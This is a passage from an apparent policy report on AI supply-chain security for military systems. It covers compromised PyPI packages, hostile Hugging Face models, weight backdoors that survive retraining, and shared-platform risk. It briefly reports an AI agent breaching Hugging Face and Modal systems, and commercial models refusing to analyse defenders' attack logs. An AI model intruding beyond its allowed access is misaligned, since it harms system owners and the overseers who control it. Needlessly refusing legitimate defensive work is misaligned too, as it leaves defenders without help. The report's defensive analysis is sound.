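Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 models of this kind on Hugging Face, the best-known public hub for AI models. Developers have since added safeguards, but researchers still found such files there in early 2025. Keras, a library often used with TensorFlow, had a similar problem with small custom functions stored inside a model. Newer versions have a safe mode but still load files from version 2.12 and earlier in the old way, so a hostile file in the older format can bypass the safe mode even when the library is up to date.

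Smith and Ingram do not give the total number of models, so their count cannot be converted to a rate. If the hub held 500,000 models at the time, 100 hostile ones would be one in 5,000, and a team that picked 20 at random would have a 0.4% chance of getting at least one. Teams do not choose models at random, though, and an attacker can imitate the name of a model that people want. The count also leaves out hostile files that nobody recognised, and it does not reflect how many people use each model.

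### Compromised packages since 2022

In 2022, PyTorch's daily test versions, called nightly builds, needed a library named torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own server. Somebody registered the same name on PyPI, and because the standard installer gives PyPI priority, it fetched that version instead. According to PyTorch, people who installed a nightly build this way on Linux between 25 and 30 December received a malicious program. It ran only if their own code loaded the library, and it then copied their system settings, login keys and up to 1,000 files from their home folder. Users of the stable version were not affected.

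The program skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more, so it would have missed the detector's 25-megabyte weights file, but it would have taken the keys to the server that holds that file. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader later claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data, but anyone whose keys were on an affected machine still had to replace them.

Ultralytics is a library for training YOLO detectors, the family that includes both models in the Dutch tests on military vehicles. It has had almost 60 million downloads, according to Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions that made victims' computers mine cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that people could download them for over 12 hours.

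The attacker first interfered with the automated process that turns Ultralytics' source code into a package. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that investigators could tell this from signed records that link a package to the process that built it. For the second round, the attacker used an old publishing token, a kind of password for software, that nobody had cancelled. Those versions had no signed records, which made them detectable. The first round had genuine records because the project's own build process had produced the bad packages, so a user who checked only the signature would have accepted them.

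The most serious case so far began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that developers run inside their build systems to look for known flaws. Akamai reports that on 19 March 2026 a group called TeamPCP used a token stolen three weeks earlier to put malicious code into 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's build component. LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many language models, was one of the projects that ran Trivy. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, this gave the group LiteLLM's publishing token, which it used to publish two malicious versions on 24 March. These versions stole login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords.

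According to Integrity360's timeline, the second bad version appeared at 10:52 UTC. Researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48 because a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until their machine crashed. At 12:44 the attackers flooded the public warning with spam and used hijacked accounts to close the discussion. PyPI blocked the package at 13:38.

LiteLLM normally gets about 3.4 million downloads a day, according to Snyk. Lil Business Blog, relaying PyPI's figures, reports more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes during the attack. At the usual rate, there would have been about 359,000 in that time. If the 119,000 covers only the compromised versions, many users were probably safe because their systems requested an older version. The number of victims is unknown, since one automated system may download the same package many times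 a day.

The same route, through an exposed token, led to malicious versions of Telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 30 April, attackers took over the publisher's account for PyTorch Lightning, a library that simplifies model training. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that the two versions stole developers' credentials and published further infected packages. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*, explains that the code ran as soon as a developer's program loaded the library.

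| Library | Dates | How the attacker got in | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | 25–30 December 2022 | Registered the same name on PyPI | Some Linux users of PyTorch's nightly builds |
| Ultralytics | 4–7 December 2024, available for over 12 hours | Build process, then an old token | Not known; almost 60 million downloads of all versions |
| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026, about 3 hours | Token stolen through a security scanner | More than 119,000 downloads |
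| PyTorch Lightning | 30 April 2026 | Publisher's account | Not known |

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Intruders can also break into a hub that distributes many models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had reached some of the company's internal data sets and several credentials used by its services. The intruder got in with a hostile data set that made the company's servers run code while processing it. OpenAI later revealed that its models were involved, according to Fortune (2026), and another company, Modal Labs, said that the intruding agent had got into its systems too.

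Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models or data sets, and it checked its published software and container images. It was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data, Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Later findings were also reassuring, but Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruder may have been able to change a package without doing so, and that data may have left by a route the examined logs didn't cover.

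This was at least the company's second breach. In 2024, someone may have viewed access tokens and other secrets belonging to applications on the hub, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*.

Teams that rely on the hub can protect themselves by keeping their own copy of every model and recording its hash on the day they download it. If the detector's developers downloaded their starting model in March, they could download it again after the July intrusion and compare the hashes. Matching hashes would show that the two files are the same. If the hashes differed, someone would have to ask the publisher, which might only have issued an update.

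A copy on a military server also lets work continue if the hub goes offline. The copy should not update automatically, because a server that copies the hub every night would also copy any bad file uploaded there. Teams that publish models also need to replace their access tokens, as Hugging Face advised, because an intruder with such a token could swap their model for a different one.

### Lohn's warning and later events

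Lohn argued in 2021 that machine learning had a culture of trust that attackers would exploit. Developers build on libraries, models and data sets that they hardly inspect and that thousands of strangers can contribute to. An attacker who altered one popular resource could reach every system built on it. States were already using this approach against ordinary software. NotPetya, Russian malware that caused more damage than any earlier cyberattack, spread through a software supply chain.

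He also found that most machine-learning libraries didn't verify the models and data they downloaded, and that some of those that did relied on MD5, an outdated hash function. An attacker can make a good file and a bad one with the same MD5 hash, so a match is weak evidence that a file is safe.

| Lohn's warning | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Popular libraries give attackers a route to many AI systems | Attackers used this route in all four cases above |
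| Pre-trained models can carry hidden harm | Hostile models appeared on Hugging Face, but they attacked the user's computer |
| Altered data sets can teach models false patterns | A hostile data set broke into Hugging Face's servers without teaching a model anything |
| Hidden triggers can survive further training | Researchers have shown this, but none of the cases above involved it |

Lohn was right about how attackers would get in, but most of those caught so far used their access to steal passwords or computing time. This may be partly because such attacks are easier to notice. LiteLLM's malware crashed a machine, and torchtriton sent files to a stranger's server. A backdoor in a model's weights does neither, so if a state had already planted a few, they probably wouldn't appear in the public record.

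Lohn wanted the US to remain the leading distributor of these resources and to avoid driving other countries to rival sites. US leadership may make it more likely that a hub's operators are honest, but it doesn't make the hub secure. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, belonged to an American company.

### Open and closed suppliers

An army that responded to these cases by buying closed software, whose source code only the supplier can read, could still be exposed, because attackers have compromised closed suppliers as well. Lohn describes how attackers, whom others have linked to China, broke into Juniper Networks and changed the code of its firewalls, which protected customers' networks all over the world. One change added a secret password that looked like leftover test code and went unnoticed for two years. Another let the attackers decrypt traffic. In the SolarWinds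 attack, Russian hackers got into many American companies and government agencies through a closed supplier's software.

Open-source projects have repaired such damage much faster. PyPI blocked LiteLLM within about three hours, and public records let outsiders investigate the Ultralytics attack during the attack itself. PyPI has also fixed a weakness that it had no record of anyone exploiting. Willison (2026) quotes its announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which prevents someone with a stolen publishing token from adding a malicious file to an old, trusted release.

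The comparison makes open source look somewhat better than it is. The spies who compromised Juniper wanted to stay hidden, while the thieves who attacked LiteLLM needed only a few hours. FutureSearch might also have found the LiteLLM malware much later if the malware had worked properly.

Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it carefully. OpenSSL, an open-source encryption tool maintained by a handful of volunteers, had a flaw called Heartbleed that exposed people's data for years. When researchers announced it in 2014, at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable. The code people read may also differ from the package they install, a risk that *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* draws from the LiteLLM case.

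Openness helps less with weights than with code, because nobody can work out how a model will behave by reading its weights. Open weights do let a team test the model without limits and keep using it if the supplier changes its terms or gets into a dispute with the government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. They also helped Hugging Face in its investigation, after the commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its network.

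GLM-5.2 comes from a Chinese company, and MITRE's SAFE-AI framework advises particular caution about Chinese models. Using it offline to analyse a log is much less risky than putting it in a drone, because it can't send anything out and an analyst can check its findings. Access to open models may not last. Axios reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was considering a ban on them.

Public tools for testing models are another benefit. DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) supported several, including Armory and APRICOT. Armory runs the same attacks against different models under the same conditions, and APRICOT is a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches. Miller (2022) reported in *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that developers could use the programme's tools to learn defences and test their products.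 The detector's developers could give their Armory settings to a second team, which could repeat the test to check the result.

Attackers can use such tools too. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) lists three open-source toolkits with dozens of attack methods for images, text and sound. One of them, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, was also part of GARD. But a state can write its own attack programs from published papers, so withholding the tools would mostly hurt small defence teams.

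Open weights are more useful to an attacker, who can use them to develop an attack that may also work on the finished detector. But RAND's small experiment suggests that secrecy alone protects a model poorly, so a better starting model may be worth the extra exposure. The developers should still keep the detector's final weights secret.

For libraries, the case for openness is stronger, provided that the team doesn't install every new version on the day it comes out.

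### Vetting the starting model

The developers first find the model through the publisher's own website rather than by searching the hub, where an imitation may have a similar name. They record the exact version, who trained it and on what data. If the publisher won't describe the data, the developers can still use the model, but they have less idea what to test for.

Next they calculate the file's hash with a modern method such as SHA-256 and compare it with one the publisher posts somewhere other than the download page. A hash on the download page adds little, because an intruder who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature is better, because forging it requires the publisher's secret key. But it shows only who signed the file, and an honest publisher can sign a malicious file, as Ultralytics' genuine records show.

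Developers can check the file format next. The safetensors format holds only numbers and their labels, so opening the file doesn't run a stored program. If the publisher offers only a pickle file, the developers can convert it on an isolated machine that they wipe afterwards, and bring only the converted file onto the platform.

They then list the version and hash of every library, model and data set they use. Lohn recommended that government projects keep such a list, often called a software bill of materials. When PyPI announced that LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were compromised, a team with one could search it for those versions in minutes. The list also shows how many outside libraries the team depends on. If each of 200 libraries has a 0.1% chance of a compromised release in a year, the chance of at least one is 18%. With 50 libraries it is 5%. PyPI advises developers to use few libraries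 and to fix the exact version and hash of each, so that an installer can't fetch a newer version automatically.

A waiting period takes almost no effort. If the developers had refused to install any version less than seven days old, they would have avoided every bad package in the table of compromises, though this wouldn't have helped Juniper's customers. The rule would also delay security fixes by a week, so it needs an exception for fixes to flaws that attackers are already using.

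The developers first load the model on an isolated machine with no passwords, publishing tokens or network connection, and record what it tries to do. The isolation has to cover the service that turns website names into addresses, because torchtriton sent out stolen files disguised as requests to that service. A firewall that blocked only ordinary web traffic would have let them through. A model that only classifies pictures doesn't need to open a network connection, so any attempt to do so is a reason to reject it. The scanner that checks the model should also run without access to the team's secrets, because a compromised scanner could expose them, as happened with Trivy.

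Finally, the developers test the model's behaviour. They run it on the publisher's test pictures, and a large difference from the published accuracy suggests that they have the wrong file or an altered one. After training the detector, they add marks to the test photographs and see whether its labels change. They also train a second detector on the same training photographs, starting from an unrelated publisher's weights. A backdoor in one set of weights is unlikely to exist in the other, so a person should look at any picture that the two detectors label differently.

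### What a hidden backdoor could survive

A backdoored model can pass almost all of these checks because its file is exactly what the publisher released, contains only numbers and never tries to open a connection. Only the behavioural tests could reveal the backdoor, and they can cover only a tiny share of possible triggers. An 8-by-8 grid of black or white squares has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns. At 1,000 pictures a second, testing them all in one position on one photograph would take about 585 million years.

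Further training on the drone photographs may not remove the backdoor either. Training changes a weight only as far as the change lowers the loss on the training pictures. If none of the 100,000 photographs contains the trigger, the weights that respond to it have little effect on the loss, so training may leave them mostly unchanged. Lohn describes a language model with this kind of backdoor that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Odd letter combinations such as "cf" still controlled its answer after others had retrained it on new data.

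A model trained on everyday pictures has no class for missile launchers, so the detector's developers replace the model's final layer with one for their own classes. An attacker who doesn't know those classes could probably make the trigger disrupt the detector, but would find it hard to make it label a launcher specifically as a lorry. Disruption might be enough to hide a launcher.

Methods for finding backdoors in finished models were immature when Lohn wrote. He found only one competition, TrojAI, which was run by a research agency of the US intelligence community and used very simple image models. An army that can't rule out a backdoor can at least compare the model's output with readings from other sensors.

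### Iron Bank

Lohn also recommended a government store of vetted components. The Pentagon has one for ordinary software, called Iron Bank, which holds hardened container images. Hardening means removing programs and settings that the software doesn't need and fixing known flaws in what remains. Platform One, an Air Force software office, runs Iron Bank for the whole department.

A contributor submits build instructions and a list of every outside file the image needs, each with its hash. Iron Bank fetches those files, checks the hashes and builds the image without an internet connection, so the build can't pick up anything that isn't on the list. Scanners then search the image for known flaws, and the contributor has to fix or explain each one before a reviewer approves the image and Iron Bank signs it.

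The offline build would have stopped an installer from automatically fetching the fake torchtriton package from PyPI. It offers less protection against a case like LiteLLM's, because a contributor could have listed the malicious version in good faith with its correct hash, and no scanner would have recognised the malware on the first morning. The delay for review might still have protected users, since the malicious versions were removed within hours.

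An approved image that passed its scans in January will probably have known flaws by March, because researchers keep finding new ones, so teams have to replace it with newer builds. If they install extra libraries into the image themselves, it is no longer the version that was checked.

The detector's developers could take their training tools from Iron Bank. But Iron Bank's scanners don't test how a model behaves, so the developers would have to vet the starting weights themselves or find another team that already has.

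## Building on a common platform or separately

If twenty teams build their AI systems on one platform, one team can vet a starting model and the other nineteen can reuse its results. All twenty can also share security staff, a login system and monitoring that few of them could afford alone. But an intruder who takes over the platform can reach all twenty systems, including the example detector. If each team runs its own servers, the intruder has to break into each team's servers separately to reach every system.

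### The Joint Common Foundation

The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was planning a platform of this kind, the Joint Common Foundation, by early 2020. According to JAIC's *JCF 101*, teams would share development environments, tools, data sets, security services and expert advice. They could also use the platform's code and contribute improvements to it. JAIC didn't intend to move the whole department onto a single AI environment, and teams would stay free to run their projects as they saw fit.

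In JAIC's *Developing the Joint Common Foundation*, its security manager, Denise Hodge, promised a "cyber-hardened" platform that would reduce risk and speed up security assessments. Her plan was to secure the infrastructure, control how data entered it, keep its authorisation up to date and monitor it continuously.

In July 2020, Tom Morton, the platform's deputy director, described how its design could limit the damage from a fault. Teams would divide each application into small services, put them in containers and control access to each service separately. A bug would usually affect only one container, JAIC reported. In the detector's case, the service that resizes photographs wouldn't have permission to open the weights file. Morton also wanted to automate the checks on data sets and models, which he said nobody had yet done in a general way.

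The platform that opened in March 2021 had only some of this. It could host data and algorithms and offered a few introductory tools, according to Breaking Defense's *JAIC’s AI Development Platform ‘Up And Running’* (2021). JAIC's director, Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, said that tools for building security into development would follow in the coming months. Customers from across the services were already sharing the platform before those tools were ready. None of these accounts shows whether teams that used it had fewer breaches than teams that didn't.

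In February 2022 the Pentagon merged JAIC with the Advana office and two other organisations to form CDAO, as CDAO (2024) told Congress. *CDAO’s Alpha-1 Portfolio Advances Pentagon’s AI Technology Development* (Cooper 2024) describes Alpha-1, a set of shared AI development tools that CDAO later offered. *Outpaced*, a CSET policy brief (Carroll 2026), lists several platforms that military teams can now build on, including the Air Force's Platform One, the Navy's Black Pearl and two commercial ones, Game Warden and Palantir's Foundry. A team that decides to share a platform therefore also has to choose which one to join.

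### What a team inherits

A control is a safeguard that the Pentagon's rules require, such as locking the server room or recording every login. Most military systems need several hundred. A system can rely on controls that its platform already provides, which is called control inheritance. Carroll estimates that a platform can satisfy more than 80% of the required controls for software designed to run on it. If a system needs 400 controls and its platform provides 80% of them, the developers have to implement the remaining 80.

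The platform may itself inherit controls from the cloud service or data centre beneath it. DISA's *Risk Management Framework* describes approved packages of physical and environmental controls for systems in the agency's data centres. A team whose system runs there doesn't have to do its own inspection of the locks and cooling.

The platform and the developers share responsibility for many controls:

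| Control | What the platform does | What the detector's developers still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Checks each user's identity | Decide who may open the weights file |
| Logging | Records who reads each file | Say which reads would be suspicious |
| Scanning | Looks for known flaws in servers and containers | Test the model for backdoors |
| Backup | Copies the files every night | Check that the copied weights are the right ones |

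Carroll doubts that AI systems used near the front, such as drone swarms, fit into today's shared services. A drone may therefore get very little from the platform, and its developers would have to secure its onboard computer themselves.

Inheritance can also hide a fault. Suppose the platform's administrators switch off logging on one storage service to save space. All twenty teams have written "inherited" next to logging in their security documents, and none of them checks it because the platform is responsible for it. An intruder could then copy the weights of all twenty models without leaving a record. Carroll points out that when a team copies a platform's assessment into its own documents by hand, the copy doesn't change after the platform is reassessed. The detector's developers could test the logging every month by opening a photograph from a test account and asking the platform's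 staff for the log entry, which takes a few minutes.

A repair to the platform also reaches all twenty teams on the same day, whereas teams with separate systems would each have to find time to install it. DoD wants developers to retest their models after such changes, because a repair can alter how a model runs. At two hours per model, one platform update means 40 hours of testing across the twenty teams. If the platform updates every week, the tests need to be automatic, or teams will start to skip them.

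### Accepting another office's approval

Reciprocity means that one office accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. Under DoD's guide, the second office still has to review the evidence and decide whether it fits the new use. Suppose the Army has approved the detector for flights over open country and the Navy wants to use it over a port. The Navy can probably accept the Army's evidence that the platform encrypts its files. But the Army's tests of how well the detector finds trucks in snowy fields are weak evidence of how well it finds trucks parked between shipping containers.

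Carroll gives three reasons why reciprocity often fails. Officials ask for different controls and paperwork, even for similar systems. Teams often can't find an earlier approval or get permission to read it. And officials gain little by accepting somebody else's assessment. Many teams therefore give up and start a new application, copying in the old documents by hand. Congress has since told the Pentagon to write a policy that requires officials to accept security analysis another component has already authorised.

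Carroll wants to go further and make acceptance automatic for certain classes of system, with continuous attack testing by AI and exceptions for systems such as nuclear command. This would save much duplicated work, but it would also spread the mistakes of a poor assessment. Suppose a system has a serious flaw that any one assessment has a 20% chance of missing. If five offices rely on a single assessment, there is a 20% chance that all five start using the flawed system. A second, independent test beforehand, with the same chance of missing the flaw, would reduce that to 4%. Offices that accept each other's assessments could use some of the time they save to run a new test.

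### Twenty systems and one platform

Suppose an army has twenty AI systems on separate servers, and each has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. The army loses an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 system a year to attackers. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

but the chance of losing all twenty is practically zero.

Suppose the army moves all twenty systems to a common platform with a 2% yearly chance of a breach, and any breach exposes every system. The average loss falls to 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 systems a year. In any given year, the army has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing all twenty systems together.

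The platform could plausibly be safer because good security staff are scarce. Carroll notes that people who understand the threats, the software and the mission are rare. Ten engineers divided among twenty systems can give each system only half of one person's time, whereas on a platform all ten can guard the same servers. But a state that could compromise twenty systems with one attack would probably put more effort into it.

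All these figures are invented, and fairly small changes to them can reverse the result:

| Assumption | Average loss, separate systems | Average loss, common platform |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Better attackers raise the platform's risk to 6% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Each system on the platform also has a 4% risk from flaws in its own code | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| A library used by all the separate systems has a 2% chance of exposing them all | 1.4 | 0.4 |

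The third row matters because a secure platform doesn't fix a badly written application. With these figures, the platform has the lower average loss only if each system's remaining risk is below about 3%. In the last row, the platform's 2% already includes any risk from the library.

An average also counts losing twenty systems as twenty times as bad as losing one. An army might cope without four of its systems for a week but be unable to fight without five. With separate, independent systems, the chance of losing five or more in a year is about 0.26%. On the platform it is 2%, nearly eight times as high, so a cautious commander might accept a higher average loss to avoid the platform.

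But that argument depends on the systems being independent. If they all use the library in the last row, the chance of losing five or more rises to about 2.3%, slightly higher than on the platform. Twenty teams that download the same tools, hire the same contractor and use the same administrator's password would get very little protection from paying for separate servers.

### The Army's memo on NGC2

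Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is an Army platform that brings together information from soldiers, sensors and vehicles for commanders. By August 2026 it combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors around Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

An early version had serious security problems. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in a memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties, and the system kept no record of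 what users did. Chiulli thought an enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

The applications had flaws of their own. The Army hadn't assessed the security of some that outside companies had supplied. One had 25 high-severity code flaws, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities, many of them possibly minor, that still needed assessment. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, quotes Chiulli's complaint about a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

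Together these faults defeat the purpose of dividing a platform into applications. If an enemy stole the account of a clerk who orders spare parts, they could see spare parts data on a separate supply system. On the platform Chiulli described, they could also see the artillery's targets, and nobody could tell afterwards what they had read.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that its engineers had already dealt with the problems during normal development. Palantir, which also worked on the prototype, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and mitigate them.

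These replies are plausible. Finding faults is a good reason to test a prototype, and Anduril had a version working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract. But Palantir's answer covers only one part of the system. A platform made of sound products can still let the wrong people in if nobody has set the permissions between them. Garciga's statement is also more cautious than Collins' headline, because a mitigation may reduce a risk without removing its cause.

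The Army has described better practices since then. Joe Welch, who oversees the programme, told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Army leaders say they have kept out vendors that couldn't meet the security requirements. In recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically cut it off while investigators checked it. Axios doesn't report whether an intruder was responsible, or whether anyone has retested the access and logging faults described in the memo.

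### From two data layers to one

From 2025 the Army tested two versions of NGC2. Anduril led work on one for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, and Lockheed Martin led work on the other for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control* said the second award would increase competition and let the Army compare software for the data layer, which collects data and passes it between applications.

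In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a single data layer for both divisions. The layer combines Lattice with Palantir's Foundry and software from a third company, Raft (U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026)). Lockheed will still lead the work at the 25th Division but will help install Anduril's data layer there. Anduril hopes to finish integrating the layer by the end of the year (DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*). After a July exercise with about 10,000 soldiers, officials said that I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, would also receive core parts of NGC2 (DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026)).

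The Army's choice lets developers write an application once for both divisions and lets testers concentrate on one data layer. It also means that a flaw in Lattice could affect both divisions and every unit that joins them. Before the decision, an attacker who had found such a flaw would have needed a different way into Lockheed's version.

The Army requires an open architecture so that any supplier can provide later upgrades, according to The Washington Times (2025). This makes it easier to replace Anduril if the company does poor work, but it doesn't give a division a second data layer to switch to during an attack.

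### Limiting how far a breach can spread

An army can keep a common platform and still reduce the chance of losing everything on it. Suppose it divides the twenty systems into four zones of five, and three-quarters of breaches stay within one zone. Or suppose it buys two platforms from different suppliers, puts ten systems on each, and breaches occur independently:

| Arrangement | Average loss per year | Chance of losing all twenty in a year |
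|---|---|---|
| One platform, 2% risk | 0.4 | 2% |
| One platform in four zones, 2% risk | 0.175 | 0.5% |
| Two platforms, 2% risk each | 0.4 | 0.04% |
| Two platforms, 3% risk each | 0.6 | 0.09% |

The fourth row allows for the likelihood that an army with two platforms spends less on protecting each.

Zones are usually the cheaper option. DoD mentions separating the network used for training or disconnecting it from other networks. On Advana, CDAO offers areas reserved for a single organisation, although a flaw in Advana's own software might let an intruder cross from one to another. Connections between zones create the same risk. Defense One (2025) reported that CDAO planned to split Advana into one part for urgent military needs and another for business records, but to keep them connected so that commanders could use supply data. Such a connection should carry only the kinds of data that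 commanders need, and no administrator's account should work on both sides. Testers can check these limits by logging in to one zone and trying to open a file in the other.

Automatic quarantine limits a breach, but an attacker could abuse it. If odd behaviour is enough to cut off the application that shows where friendly units are, an enemy might provoke such behaviour just before an attack. A unit needs to know which applications the software may cut off automatically and which require a person's decision.

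Separate encryption keys protect against theft. If each team holds its own key, an intruder who copies the platform's storage gets twenty sets of unreadable files. The detector's training program has to decrypt the photographs to use them, though, so an intruder on the machine that runs it can still read them. Keys also don't stop anyone from deleting the files. Teams need a safe copy of each key, because losing one destroys the data as surely as an attacker would. (DoD's guide uses this effect on purpose: to destroy old data in a cloud, the owner destroys the key.)

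Zero-trust access would address the worst fault described in Chiulli's memo, because the platform would check each request against the user's clearance and duties. The clerk's stolen account would open only the supply application. DoD's guide does not specify how to apply zero trust to AI systems, so teams have to work out the details themselves. If each check takes five milliseconds, checking each of the detector's 100,000 photographs adds about eight minutes to each pass through the data, or about seven hours over 50 passes. The developers could instead give the training program permission to read that one data set until the run ends.

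Soldiers in the field have less patience for security checks. An earlier version of NGC2's tablet software made them repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to replace this with a single login and further checks in the background. Soldiers told DefenseScoop in July that the tablets also lose their connection fairly often. If a tablet can't reach the service that checks permissions, it has to lock the soldier out or rely on permissions it has stored. Stored permissions that last eight hours would let the soldier keep working while disconnected, but an enemy who captured the unlocked tablet could also use them until they expired.

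Independent copies help when an attacker deletes or alters something, but they have to be on another system with separate administrator accounts, and they have to go back to before the attack. If an intruder altered the detector's weights 30 days ago and the platform keeps only 14 days of backups, every backup contains the altered file. A copy can be as simple as a map on a whiteboard. Some soldiers kept maps this way during the July exercise because they were still learning to use the tablets, and those maps would have survived a cyberattack.

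A second supplier gives the best protection against losing everything, but it is the most expensive of these measures. Both platforms need security staff, developers have to make their applications work on each, and units have to practise switching. The platforms also need separate underlying services, because two suppliers that rent the same cloud or use the same login service can fail together. Ukraine's forces have used technology from many American companies, and Carroll credits the speed of that work for the forces' ability to keep fighting through Russian cyberattacks. The example supports using several suppliers to get new technology quickly, but it doesn't show that one could have taken over another's job, because companies such as SpaceX, Microsoft and Palantir mostly supply different things.

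The platform is probably still the better place for one small team to train its detector, provided the platform's access rules and logs pass a few tests. The team already keeps its signing key off the platform, and it should keep several dated copies of the weights off it too.

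## Approving the system and watching it in use

The example detector's developers can test it and sign its weights, but they can't approve it for a mission themselves. In the Pentagon, an authorising official decides whether a system may operate and accepts the remaining risk. The official relies on evidence that other people collected, and that evidence becomes less reliable as the model and the battlefield change.

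### What the official receives

The Pentagon's risk management framework has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. The team works out how much harm a breach would do, then selects controls to match and puts them in place. An assessor checks the controls, an official decides whether to authorise the system, and the team monitors it from then on. Under DoD's AI guide, the infrastructure layer goes through all seven steps. The model goes through a shorter review called Assess Only, without needing its own authorisation, and the team adds the results to the infrastructure's file.

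For the drone, the file would include scans of the onboard computer, its settings, and the assessor's findings on each control. For the detector, it would include the source of the starting weights, an account of the training, the software bill of materials, a record of changes, and the results of scans and tests.

A team can usually put a new model on an approved drone without a new authorisation, though the official can require one. This saves time for developers who retrain every month. But new weights may change the drone's behaviour more than any other update, and a scan of the weights file won't reveal the change. The official and the developers should agree beforehand which changes, such as a different starting model or photographs from a new source, need a new authorisation.

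The team lists unrepaired faults in a plan of action and milestones. If a scan finds a fault rated high or critical that nobody can fix before deployment, the official can either refuse authorisation or justify the risk in that plan. A system without enough evidence can get only a limited authorisation, with conditions. The plan might record that the detector misses launchers under patterned sheets, that the developers will retrain it by June, and that until then an analyst must check every lorry near a suspected launch site.

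Under DoD's guide, authorising officials aren't responsible for a model's performance, although test scores should inform their decisions. This division is awkward when something like the patterned sheet makes a model miss a launcher. Testers may treat the miss as a security problem because an enemy caused it, while security staff may treat it as an accuracy problem. The plan should name one person responsible for fixing it.

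In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a five-phase process, under a new name, that replaces the framework, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart of the new process, assigns all seven old steps to the new phases, so the work described here remains. The AI guide is also still in use. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires AI coding tools for the Pentagon's proprietary software to meet the guide and have formal approval (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*).

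### Choosing controls

Assessors trained on ordinary computer systems may not think to ask about labels or weights. Kressel and colleagues designed SAFE-AI to help by adding to the prepare, select and assess steps. An organisation first brings in AI specialists and reconsiders how much AI risk it will tolerate. The team then takes a threat, such as one from ATLAS, and looks up the controls that address it in the environment, platform, model and data. All the controls come from a NIST catalogue that federal agencies already use.

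The same control may need a different check for the platform, the model and the data. To check integrity, for example, an assessor could ask whether anyone has altered the programs installed on the platform, whether the model weights on the drone match the ones the developers tested, and whether anyone has changed a label in the data since the brigade supplied it. If the file has only one tick next to "integrity", the official can't tell which of these the assessor checked.

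SAFE-AI also includes more than 30 pages of interview questions and answers for assessors, and it discusses the risk that remains after a team applies the controls. This is useful to an official who has to accept that risk. But matching every threat to a control doesn't show how well the control works.

DoD's guide has its own lists, which mark each control as relevant to the infrastructure, the model or both. Some of these marks are questionable. For systems in use, the guide marks contingency plans as relevant only to the infrastructure, and its monitoring list does the same with trend analysis. A team that followed the lists literally might track the load on its servers but not changes in the detector's answers. DoD expects teams to adapt the lists, so they can apply these controls to the model too.

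### What 300 clean tests can support

Suppose the developers test the detector on 300 random pictures of launchers, and it recognises every one. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^300

A detector that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing this test with no failures, and one that fails more often has a lower chance. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a test of n trials with no failures, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

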